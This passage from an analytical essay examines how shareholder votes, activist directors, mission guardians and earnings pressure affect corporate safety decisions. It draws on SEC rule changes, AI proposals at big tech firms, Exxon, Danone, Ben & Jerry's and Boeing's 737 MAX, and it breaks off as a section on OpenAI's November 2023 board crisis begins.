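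The SEC expects abolishing the rule to save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, but it puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits, an omission McRitchie (2026) criticizes in *Lobby Day*. McRitchie campaigns for shareholder proposals and files them himself, but his criticism is fair. The SEC's figure is also far smaller than the effects in the academic studies, whichever of them is right. A 0.1% change in the value of one $20 billion company is $20 million.

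Public comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could adopt the change before the 2027 season. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that lawsuits might delay it and that some investors fear a "race to the bottom" between states. Companies can keep the old system voluntarily, and *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Microsoft has agreed to do so through 2027. Researchers have already lost the SEC decisions that Matsusaka and colleagues relied on, and could lose most of the close votes too.

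### Votes on AI

Shareholders have also used proposals to ask technology companies about AI. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

Much of the latest fall in support seems to come from new, less popular proposals. Support for proposals resubmitted in 2026 hardly changed. A request that Amazon explain how it would meet its climate targets despite AI's demand for energy got 20.1% in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026. Support for a report on the risks of improperly using outside data to train AI went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta.

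Alphabet and Meta's results also understate support among outside investors, because the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. They control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. The last column of the table shows estimated support among outside investors, assuming that the founders voted against each proposal and that all other shareholders voted. If some outside investors didn't vote, the true figures are higher.

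| Company | Proposal | Support | Without founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services | Over 26% | – |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on AI and climate targets | 18.4% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI training data | 12.3% | 26% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on AI training data | 10.2% | 26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI and climate targets | 7.4% | 16% |
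| Meta, 2026 | Report on AI and climate targets | 6.9% | 18% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 8% |

After this adjustment, the votes at the four companies look much more alike. About a quarter of outside investors want a report on data or misuse, and about a sixth want one on climate. Far fewer want to tell the board how to organise its oversight of AI. Amazon's shareholders gave almost no support to a proposal for a workers' council to advise on AI.

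The Microsoft proposal concerns whether customers such as armed forces use the company's technology to violate human rights. A Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders have filed it again for the meeting on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Together they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as the group that filed it in 2025.

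The table contains no proposal to delay or withhold an AI model, and none of the proposals in it came near a majority. The founders of Alphabet and Meta can defeat any proposal at their companies, however many other investors support it. Researchers therefore have no close votes from which to estimate how the market would price even a modest AI safety measure at these companies.

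## Directors with a mission: ExxonMobil, Danone and Ben & Jerry's

A board can ignore most shareholder proposals, so people who want a company to change sometimes seek power over the board. ExxonMobil's shareholders elected three directors nominated by a climate campaign. Danone's shareholders wrote the chief executive's social mission into the company's statutes. At Ben & Jerry's, a merger contract gave power to directors whom the company's owner could not dismiss. All three arrangements faced a serious test in 2021.

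| | ExxonMobil | Danone | Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | Election of three directors out of 12 | Mission in the statutes | Merger contract of 2000 |
| Who could remove the people with the mission | Shareholders | The board | Only the independent directors |
| Share price | Up by at most 1.1% after the vote | Up about 3% when the chief executive left | Owner's shares fell, mostly on other news |
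| What followed | More oil production | The mission stayed | The owner sold the disputed business |

### Engine No. 1 wins seats at Exxon

Engine No. 1 was a new investment fund with about $250 million in assets, according to *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). It owned about $40 million of Exxon's shares, or 0.02% of the company. In December 2020 it wrote to Exxon's board with four demands, which *The Illusion of Success* (Sharfman, 2021) quotes from the fund's filings. It wanted Exxon to add directors with a record of success in energy, tie executive pay more closely to shareholders' returns, fund only projects that would break even at much lower oil and gas prices, and seriously consider investing in clean energy.

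Only the last of these was directly about the climate, and the fund argued for it on financial grounds, saying that Exxon would be left with expensive projects that lost money if the world burned less oil. Engine No. 1 thus presented climate change as an internalised risk, although most of the harm from Exxon's emissions falls on other people.

Exxon was in a weak position to argue back. It had lost $22.4 billion in 2020 (Fortune, 2021), and Engine No. 1 pointed out that Exxon had more debt than ever before. Exxon's lead director told the fund that its nominees didn't meet the board's criteria, which he described as having run a very large company. But few of Exxon's own directors knew the energy business, and MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* identifies this as the campaign's underlying complaint. The Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS told ESG Investor that it backed Engine No. 1 partly because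 of Exxon's "poor capital allocation". Early in 2021 Exxon added three directors of its own choosing, but Engine No. 1 continued its campaign.

On 26 May 2021, shareholders elected three of the fund's four nominees. *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021), by the law firm Skadden, says small private investors, who usually side with management, reportedly owned 40% of the shares. The fund therefore needed votes from the big asset managers. BlackRock voted for three of the fund's nominees and Vanguard for two. Skadden calls this the first board election that was truly about ESG issues. An analyst in Morningstar's *Activist Wins Two Exxon Board Seats* thought the result had more to do with Exxon's poor returns, and left his estimate of the company's value unchanged.

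Exxon's share price moved little after the result. It rose by as much as 1.1%, according to InvestmentNews' *Exxon activist wins historic board seats* (2021), on a day when the S&P 500 gained 0.2%. If Exxon's unexplained daily movement had a standard deviation of 1.5%, a rise of this size is well within the normal range. The shares had already gained more than 40% that year, but so had much of the industry as oil prices recovered.

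Sharfman correctly concludes that there is no evidence the campaign produced abnormal returns, but he relies on an opinion article that credits oil prices for the rise and does no event study. An event study would have had little chance of finding an effect, because any gain would be spread over a campaign of almost six months in which the oil price mattered far more.

The vote's effect is also unusually hard to isolate because two other climate decisions came on the same day. A Dutch court ordered Royal Dutch Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, and 61% of votes at Chevron favoured a proposal to cut emissions from the use of its products. Over the five trading days centred on 26 May, large oil and gas companies in Europe and North America lost an average of 2.1% relative to their national markets, or about $36 billion in total. Most of the fall came in the two days before the three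 decisions. Investors may have anticipated the decisions, or something else may have moved oil shares that week. The Shell ruling seems the most likely of the three to have worried investors, because only it legally required a company to cut emissions. An appeal court struck out the 45% target in 2024.

The campaign made little sense as an investment in Exxon. Engine No. 1 budgeted $30 million for it, so its $40 million of shares would have had to rise by 75% to cover the cost. Exxon was worth about $175 billion in December 2020. If the campaign had raised that by 1%, shareholders would have gained $1.75 billion in total, of which Engine No. 1 would have received $400,000. Sharfman thinks the fund expected publicity to be its reward, since it launched a $100 million exchange-traded fund within a month of the vote. Few investors can expect that kind of reward, and Sharfman (2023) later noted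 that nobody had tried a similar campaign at another listed fossil fuel company.

### What Exxon did next

Exxon's first plan after the vote, published in December 2021, aimed to cut company-wide emissions by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to fDi Intelligence. Exxon also increased its planned spending on low-carbon projects. Early in 2021 it had announced $3 billion through 2025, and by the end of 2024 it planned to spend $30 billion through 2030.

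Oil production grew much more. In May 2024 Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large producer in the Permian Basin of Texas. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Exxon's output there had grown from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the vote to 1.3 million, and would reach about 2 million by 2027. The three directors went along with the deal. Exxon also sued shareholders who had filed a climate proposal, and continued the case after they withdrew the proposal.

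In December 2025 Exxon cut its planned low-carbon spending from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its chief executive, Darren Woods, blamed weak demand from customers and less supportive government policies (Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025)). About 60% of the remaining money was meant to reduce other companies' emissions, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. In the same announcement, ExxonMobil (2025) raised its 2030 profit target by $5 billion and said it would meet its 2030 emissions-intensity goals in 2026. Intensity means emissions per unit of production, so a company can meet such a goal while its total emissions rise. The goals also leave out the emissions from burning Exxon's products, which are far larger.

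The new directors had campaigned for projects that could make money at low oil prices, and Exxon says Pioneer's wells can, so it would be unfair to say they broke their promises. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, oil prices rose sharply and the financial case for producing less oil looked much weaker. The three directors had no separate mandate to protect the climate, and the shareholders who had elected them could vote them out. BP and Shell, which had made stronger promises to move away from oil, also retreated, so the pressures on Exxon were not unique to its board. Even so, Exxon might have spent less on carbon capture without the new directors.

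### Danone and Emmanuel Faber

Emmanuel Faber, chairman and chief executive of the French food company Danone, wanted its mission in writing. In June 2020 more than 99% of shareholder votes favoured making Danone an *entreprise à mission* (company with a mission), a status that French law had introduced the year before. Faber told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's only social responsibility was to increase its profits.

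The status requires a company to put a purpose and a set of social and environmental goals in its statutes. A mission committee monitors progress, and an independent auditor checks it. Danone's goals covered health, the environment, its employees and inclusive growth. But the committee couldn't overrule the board, and the statutes didn't specify how much profit Danone should give up for any of the goals. Shareholders could therefore vote for the mission without agreeing to any particular sacrifice, so the 99% vote is much less impressive than it sounds.

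The pandemic then hit Danone harder than its main rivals. Restaurant closures reduced its bottled water sales. Comparable sales across the company fell 1.5% in 2020, and the operating margin dropped from 15.2% to 14.0%. Danone's shares lost about 27% over the year, while Nestlé's and Unilever's were roughly unchanged. According to press comparisons in early 2021, Danone's share price had risen about 3% since Faber became chief executive in 2014, against 45% for Nestlé and 72% for Unilever. In November 2020 Faber announced a reorganisation that would cut up to 2,000 jobs, which also lost him support among people who had liked the mission.

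Two investment firms then campaigned against him. Bluebell Capital, a small London fund, wanted a new chief executive and a separate chair. Artisan Partners, an American firm with about 3% of the shares, wanted an independent chair, a halt to the reorganisation and the sale of weak brands. On 1 March 2021 the board agreed to split the two jobs and keep Faber as chairman. The activists said this wasn't enough, and on 14 March the board removed him from both posts.

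Danone's shares rose by about 3% the next day, while the French market hardly moved. That added about €1.2 billion to the value of a company worth roughly €40 billion. If the share's unexplained daily movement had a standard deviation of 1.5%, the rise was two standard deviations from zero, just enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The full effect of his departure was probably larger, because investors had already known for two weeks that he would step down as chief executive.

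The rise shows that investors were glad to see Faber go. It is poor evidence that they disliked the mission, because neither activist had asked Danone to drop it, and Faber's successor as chief executive, Antoine de Saint-Affrique, kept it. Bluebell was itself campaigning at the time against the chemical company Solvay for discharging waste into the sea in Tuscany.

Poor results explain Faber's removal better than the mission does. The mission may have contributed by taking up his time or making it easier to portray him as distracted, and investors may have expected his successor to take it less seriously. But the board probably would not have dismissed him nine months after a 99% vote if Danone's shares had kept pace with Nestlé's. Danone's statutes protected the wording of the mission but not the job of the person most committed to it.

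### The board that Unilever couldn't dismiss

Ben & Jerry's had tried to solve that problem two decades earlier. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the Vermont ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an unusual division of power, which *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes in detail. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while a board of 11 had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever filled two of the board's seats, and the nine independent directors chose their colleagues and successors.

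For about 20 years the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. During those years the directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but never did.

The board of Ben & Jerry's and Unilever fell out publicly over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s and sold it in Israel and in Israeli settlements in occupied territory. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, resolved to end sales in the settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger couldn't stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that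 the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board publicly objected that it had never agreed to this.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the occupied territory under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever within a week. Under a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups of Mittal's choosing, subject to its reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers.

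Even that didn't last. Unilever refused to fund the first groups Mittal picked, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, saying Unilever was blocking donations and public statements about Gaza. In 2025 Unilever cut off the roughly $5 million a year that Ben & Jerry's gave to its charitable foundation. Unilever also removed the brand's chief executive, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest at its treatment of the company.

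In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Magnum has said it will appoint a new independent chair, who will choose new directors. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

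### What the dispute cost Unilever

Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week after the announcement and more than a fifth over six months, taking $20 billion to $26 billion off its value. Fried and Reiter give a loss of almost $10 billion over a very short period, and mention that Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time.

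Unilever's results probably explain most of that loss. Ben & Jerry's made its announcement on a Monday. That Thursday, Unilever warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its profit margin, and its shares fell by as much as 6%. Fried and Reiter's source for the loss is an article about Thursday's fall, and its headline attributes the fall to commodity prices. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% fall is about $9 billion, nearly all of the loss they cite.

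Subtracting 6 points from the 8% fall leaves about 2% for the rest of the week. London's FTSE 100 had also fallen 2.3% on the Monday because of fears about Covid. Whatever effect the announcement had was too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the share price.

The six-month figure has a similar flaw. The six months after the announcement ended in mid-January 2022, when investors learned that Unilever had offered £50 billion for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Unilever's shares fell by about 7% in a day. The failed bid helps explain why Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement that September. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had advised Jope to end the boycott, had joined Unilever's board by then, so that dispute may have played a part too, but Jope had bigger problems.

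The pension-fund sales, at least, were a direct response. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six, including New York, Florida and Texas, ordered their pension funds to sell. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, or about 0.7% of Unilever's value. Other investors bought those shares, and the sales probably had little lasting effect on the price because they provided no new information about Unilever's profits. But the laws turned a political decision into a risk for the company. In March 2025, nearly three years after Unilever gave up the Israeli business, at least nine states still had Unilever or Ben & Jerry's on their lists.

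Unilever paid for lawyers, executives' time and the settlement with the board. The settlement's known promises add up to about $25 million over ten years, less than 0.02% of the company's value. The dispute was expensive for an ice cream brand, but there is no good evidence that it cost Unilever's shareholders billions.

### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter build a general theory on this episode. It concerns mission guardians, who are directors or trustees that investors do not choose and who can put a company's social mission above investors' interests. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push them towards profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't remove them, and a goal such as benefiting society is too vague to base pay on, so little can correct a guardian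 with bad judgement. Such a guardian may hurt both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

They find only three companies that have both such guardians and a sharp conflict between mission and profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 as another case of double trouble. They think Anthropic is safer for investors because a large enough majority of shareholders can remove its guardians. They leave out companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which are controlled by a trust or foundation that needs the profits to pay for its charitable work, and Patagonia, which has no outside investors. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

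The distinction between these companies is sensible, but it leaves only one precedent from outside AI, which worked tolerably for 21 years. If such a board is equally likely to break down each year, one breakdown after 21 years is consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from about one in 800 to one in six. Investors would view those two risks very differently.

Ben & Jerry's also fits the theory less well than Fried and Reiter suggest. They say that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim, because Zinger went from holding a licence to owning the business. But he had been selling ice cream in the settlements for decades and would presumably have continued if the board had done nothing. The dispute made his position more secure, but it also meant that Ben & Jerry's stopped profiting from sales its directors considered wrong. After years of conflict, the directors had failed to end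 the sales but had obtained some money for Palestinian farmers, which is a poor result for their mission, though not clearly worse than if they had done nothing.

Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the decision fell outside the mission. The merger documents listed aims such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". If they are right, the case shows a real danger that guardians whom nobody can remove will take up causes of their own. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when guardians stick to their mission.

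A safety decision would also divide guardians and investors less sharply than a boycott, at least if an accident would hurt the company. No American state orders its pension fund to sell shares in a company that delays a dangerous product. If the harm would fall entirely on outsiders, the conflict could be as severe as at Ben & Jerry's, and that case doesn't show how investors would price it.

Fried and Reiter's argument about the limits of guardians' power is better supported. They point out that when guardians at one company turn down profitable business, competitors without guardians can take it. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors could announce that the licence would end, but Unilever controlled the company's operations and transferred the business to the man they had tried to stop. The business continued without a competitor having to take it.

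## Earnings pressure and spending on safety

Managers make most decisions about safety, such as how many inspectors to employ and how often to service a machine, without taking them to the board or a shareholder vote. Investors seldom hear about these decisions, but the share price can still influence them because managers have a good idea how investors will react to the next set of results.

### Why managers care about the next quarter

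Listed American companies report earnings every three months, and analysts publish forecasts of earnings per share beforehand. A company's shares can fall sharply if it misses a forecast by even a small amount. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when its earnings for late 2004 came in one cent below the forecast. Investors assume that a healthy company could have found the extra cent somewhere, so they take a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble.

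Executives also have their own money at stake, because companies pay them partly in shares that they can sell only once the shares vest, several years later. A chief executive who is about to sell shares gains from a high price that month, whatever happens afterwards. A low price also puts executives' jobs at risk, because it makes the company cheaper to take over and gives activist investors an argument for new management, as Faber found at Danone.

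These pressures can distort decisions even if managers fool nobody. Suppose investors believe that every company adds ten cents to its earnings per share by postponing maintenance. If a company postpones nothing and reports $1.80, investors will assume it really earned $1.70, so its managers have a reason to postpone maintenance too. The economist Jeremy Stein set out this logic in the late 1980s. Lewellen, a finance professor at Dartmouth, thinks real markets work this way, with some manipulation continuing even though everyone expects it (Tuck School of Business' *Do managers cut investment when they plan to sell stock*).

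### What finance chiefs admit

The best-known evidence comes from *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which surveyed financial executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 more. About 80% of the executives surveyed said that if their company looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. In the same situation, 55% would delay a new project even at a small cost in value, and only 8% would change their accounting assumptions.

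Another question described a project that would return 16% a year at a company with a 12% cost of capital. The project was worth doing, but it would take ten cents off that quarter's earnings per share, which analysts had forecast at $1.90.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
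| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The drop is largest when the project would make the company miss a forecast it would otherwise meet. Technology companies were more sensitive to this, averaging 51% against 61% for other companies. Bonuses seem to matter less than reputation. 77% of executives said that hitting targets helped their management team's reputation outside the company, while only 40% said it helped employees earn bonuses. One executive said in an interview, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

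In the survey's most quoted result, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value for smooth earnings, meaning profits that vary little from year to year. Most had only small or moderate sacrifices in mind. People often miscite the figure as a finding about earnings targets. The response rate was about 10%, and the survey grouped maintenance with advertising in one answer option, so no executive specifically admitted to cutting safety.

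Private companies also seem to face pressure to meet earnings benchmarks, so the stock market may not be the main cause. Executives at the 46 private companies in the survey were at least as willing to cut discretionary spending (86%) as those at listed companies. Far fewer of them worried about a share price, but 70% said that meeting earnings benchmarks helped them keep promises to lenders, compared with 27% at listed companies.

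### Injuries at companies that just hit the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used injury records to look for an effect of earnings pressure on workplace safety. Between 2002 and 2011, many American factories, warehouses and shops had to report injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Caskey and Ozel matched these reports to the 868 companies that owned the sites, producing more than 35,000 yearly observations. They focused on companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research suggested that many such companies had strained to meet the forecast.

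The median site at these companies had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 elsewhere. After controlling for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injuries rose most where discretionary spending fell or output per worker increased, which suggests that employees had less training and supervision, or worked faster or longer hours.

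The comparison group included companies that had just missed their forecasts and had presumably been under similar pressure. The extra injuries therefore seem to come from what companies do to meet their forecasts. However, a late rush of orders might both lift a company just past its forecast and cause more accidents, without any manager cutting corners.

The link was weaker where unions were strong, in states where injuries raised companies' insurance costs more, and at companies that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a bad safety record. This is what one would expect if managers take more care when the company bears the cost of the harm. Caskey and Ozel think managers mostly lose sight of safety while chasing a target, rather than deliberately trading it away. The distinction affects the remedy, because a manager who has forgotten about safety might respond to a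 reminder.

Pollution is closer to a purely external harm and follows a similar pattern. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study that found American companies released 15% more toxins when they barely met their earnings forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin.

Other research suggests that analysts can also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in the chief executive's contract. This is compatible with earnings pressure harming safety, because analysts can both set forecasts that tempt managers to cut corners on safety and question them about accidents. The temptation is strongest when earnings are close to the forecast, but analysts can ask about accidents at any time.

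UCLA Anderson Review reports that companies' safety records improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought them and took them off the stock market. Private-equity firms usually plan to sell again within a few years, and a buyer will inspect the safety record. The improvement is surprising because these buyouts usually load the company with debt, and Cohn and Wardlaw found in 2016 that companies with more debt had higher injury rates. Perhaps no longer having to meet quarterly forecasts improved safety enough to outweigh the effect of the debt, or perhaps the new owners managed the companies better.

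### Vesting shares and going public

Injury studies can't easily separate earnings pressure from everything else that happens in a busy quarter. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses a source of pressure that is easier to isolate, the dates when chief executives' shares and options vest. Boards usually set these dates years in advance, so the timing has little to do with how good the company's investment opportunities are in a particular quarter.

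The data cover 26,724 company-quarters from 2006 to 2010. When unusually many shares vested (one standard deviation more), the chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter, and growth in research and capital spending slowed by an annualized 0.2% of the company's assets, or $1.8 million a year for the median company. The company was also more likely to issue good news about its coming earnings, and chief executives' share sales clustered just after such news.

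Cutting investment isn't always a mistake, since some chief executives invest too much. Edmans and colleagues found no sign that the companies were controlling their other costs better, which makes it less likely that the cuts were part of an efficiency drive, but they couldn't observe whether the lost projects were worthwhile. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) addressed this problem by examining share buybacks and acquisitions. Companies did both more often when more of the chief executive's shares were vesting, and their share returns over the following years were worse.

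A stock market listing brings all of these pressures at once, but companies choose when to list, often just after a breakthrough that they are unlikely to repeat. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compares companies that completed an initial public offering (IPO) with others that filed for one and withdrew. Companies also choose whether to withdraw, so Bernstein used short-term movements in the Nasdaq index, which companies do not control. If the index falls in the two months after a company files, the company is much more likely to call off its IPO, and the fall should affect its research five years later only through that decision. As a check, Bernstein found that Nasdaq movements outside those two months did not predict later innovation.

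Going public reduced the quality of companies' patents by about 40% over five years, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not change. Andrews (2013) reports that inventors were 18% more likely to leave after an IPO, and that patent quality fell by 48% among those who stayed. The newly listed companies bought more technology from outside, and acquired patents grew to almost a third of their portfolios. Patent quality fell less where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove, which suggests that fear for their jobs made managers more conventional.

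The implications for safety are unclear. Long-term safety research resembles the ambitious work that these companies gave up, because it takes years to produce results and is hard to explain to investors. But a company that takes fewer technical risks may also have fewer accidents. Bernstein measured only innovation, and the companies he studied went public between 1985 and 2003.

### When investors reward patience

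Investors don't always object to spending that pays off late. In a 1990 study of 95 announcements of higher research spending, Chan, Martin and Kensinger found that share prices rose on average, even when the company's earnings were falling. The gain came from high-technology companies, while low-technology companies' shares fell. Edmans and colleagues report that Flammer and Bansal found better long-run performance at companies where shareholder proposals for longer-term executive pay narrowly passed than at companies where they narrowly failed.

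Still, investors sometimes notice the harm from a cut only later. Edmans and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Bhojraj and others, which found that when companies beat forecasts by cutting discretionary spending, their share prices rose but later fell back.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every three (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that too much emphasis on quarterly results may encourage short-term decisions, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes Rule Change to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*. A group of Wharton professors replied that the SEC was overstating the benefits and understating the harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).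 Britain required quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014, and research that Rajgopal co-wrote found no clear effect on investment when the rule began or when it ended, which gives the professors some support.

Less frequent reporting wouldn't show investors how much a company spends on safety. Companies publish their research spending as a separate figure, so investors can reward it, but UCLA Anderson Review notes that safety spending is included in general expenses. Suppose a company's shares trade at 20 times its yearly profit, and it cuts inspections to save $50 million a year. If investors see only higher profits that they expect to last, they will value the company at $1 billion more. Now suppose the cut also raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 2%. That costs shareholders an average of $100 million a year, twice the savings, so the company is worth $1 billion less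 than before the cut. The share price may not reflect this until the accident happens.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

From 2013 to 2018 Boeing spent about $41 billion buying back its shares, roughly twice what it spent on research and development. The buybacks reduced the number of shares by about a quarter, which raised earnings per share. The share price rose about 380%, from $75 at the end of 2012 to $359 in late October 2018, while the S&P 500 rose 86%.

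During those years Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading triggered it again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, for 20 months in America.

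| Event | Trading days | Boeing | S&P 500 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash | 29 October 2018 | −6.6% | −0.7% | −5.9 |
| Lion Air crash, longer window | 29–31 October 2018 | −1.2% | +2.0% | −3.2 |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash | 11–12 March 2019 | −11.2% | +1.8% | −13.0 |
| Door panel failure | 8 January 2024 | −8.0% | +1.4% | −9.4 |

Boeing's shares fell unusually far on the day of the Lion Air crash, though a report of new American tariffs on China, an important market for Boeing, came out the same afternoon. Over three days, the difference between the shares' return and the index's was only slightly more than one standard error, assuming an unexplained daily movement of 1.5%. On 1 March 2019 the shares closed at a record of about $440, up 23% since the Friday before the crash, while the S&P 500 had gained 5%.

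Investors already knew by then that American regulators had warned airlines about the faulty sensor readings in November, and newspapers had reported that Boeing never told pilots about MCAS. But investors had reasons to blame Lion Air, which had a poor safety record and had kept flying the plane despite problems on earlier flights. They didn't know that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated in December that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. That analysis became public a year later.

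Boeing's share price could have reached a record even if investors had considered the danger. If they had seen a 10% chance of a design fault that would cost Boeing $30 billion, they would have taken $3 billion off its value, or little more than 1%. Nobody would notice a reduction that small in a share price that had just risen 23%.

The stock market responded quickly to the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and by roughly the right amount. Boeing lost about $27 billion of market value in two days, or $31 billion relative to the index. By late 2020 the direct costs had reached about $20 billion, mostly from compensating airlines and slowing production, and Boeing had also lost orders. Its shares ended 2019 at $326, 23% below their price before the crash. The pandemic then stopped most air travel, which makes the two disasters' effects on the share price hard to separate after that.

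Airlines were much better placed than passengers to make Boeing pay. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. This included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $244 million fine. The families also brought their own lawsuits. Boeing therefore bore most of the cost of the risk it had taken, and a safer design would have been an excellent investment for shareholders, but managers could not have learned this from the share price beforehand.

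Boeing's share buybacks didn't use up money it needed to fix the 737 MAX. The company spent $9 billion on its own shares in 2018 and could also have afforded software that compared two sensors, which was roughly the eventual fix. The documented pressures came partly from competition with Airbus and partly from a sales contract. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a reason to play down any difference from older 737s. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. None of this shows that anyone knowingly accepted a crash. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

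The share price did no better at predicting the next failure. Boeing's shares rose by more than 40% in the last ten weeks of 2023, even though the company had found wrongly drilled holes in some 737s that summer and asked airlines in late December to check for loose bolts in the rudder system. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, though nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and hadn't put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing lost about $12 billion in market value on the next trading day.

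Five years earlier, in January 2019, the machinists' union had said that Boeing planned to cut about 900 quality inspectors over two years. Boeing argued that better tools and processes made many inspections unnecessary. Nobody has shown that those inspectors would have noticed the missing bolts, and Boeing may have been right about many of the jobs. But a decision like this could make planes less safe without affecting the share price. If each inspector cost $120,000 a year, the cut would save $108 million, about 1% of Boeing's 2018 profit. Even if Boeing had announced the whole plan at once and investors had expected the saving to last, the shares should have risen by only about 1%, less than they typically moved in a day for no visible reason.

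## OpenAI in November 2023: a board overruled without a share price

Boeing's share price took years to reflect its managers' decisions about safety. OpenAI had no listed shares in November 2023, but within five days its investors, employees and main business partner overturned the board's decision to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### From Friday to Tuesday

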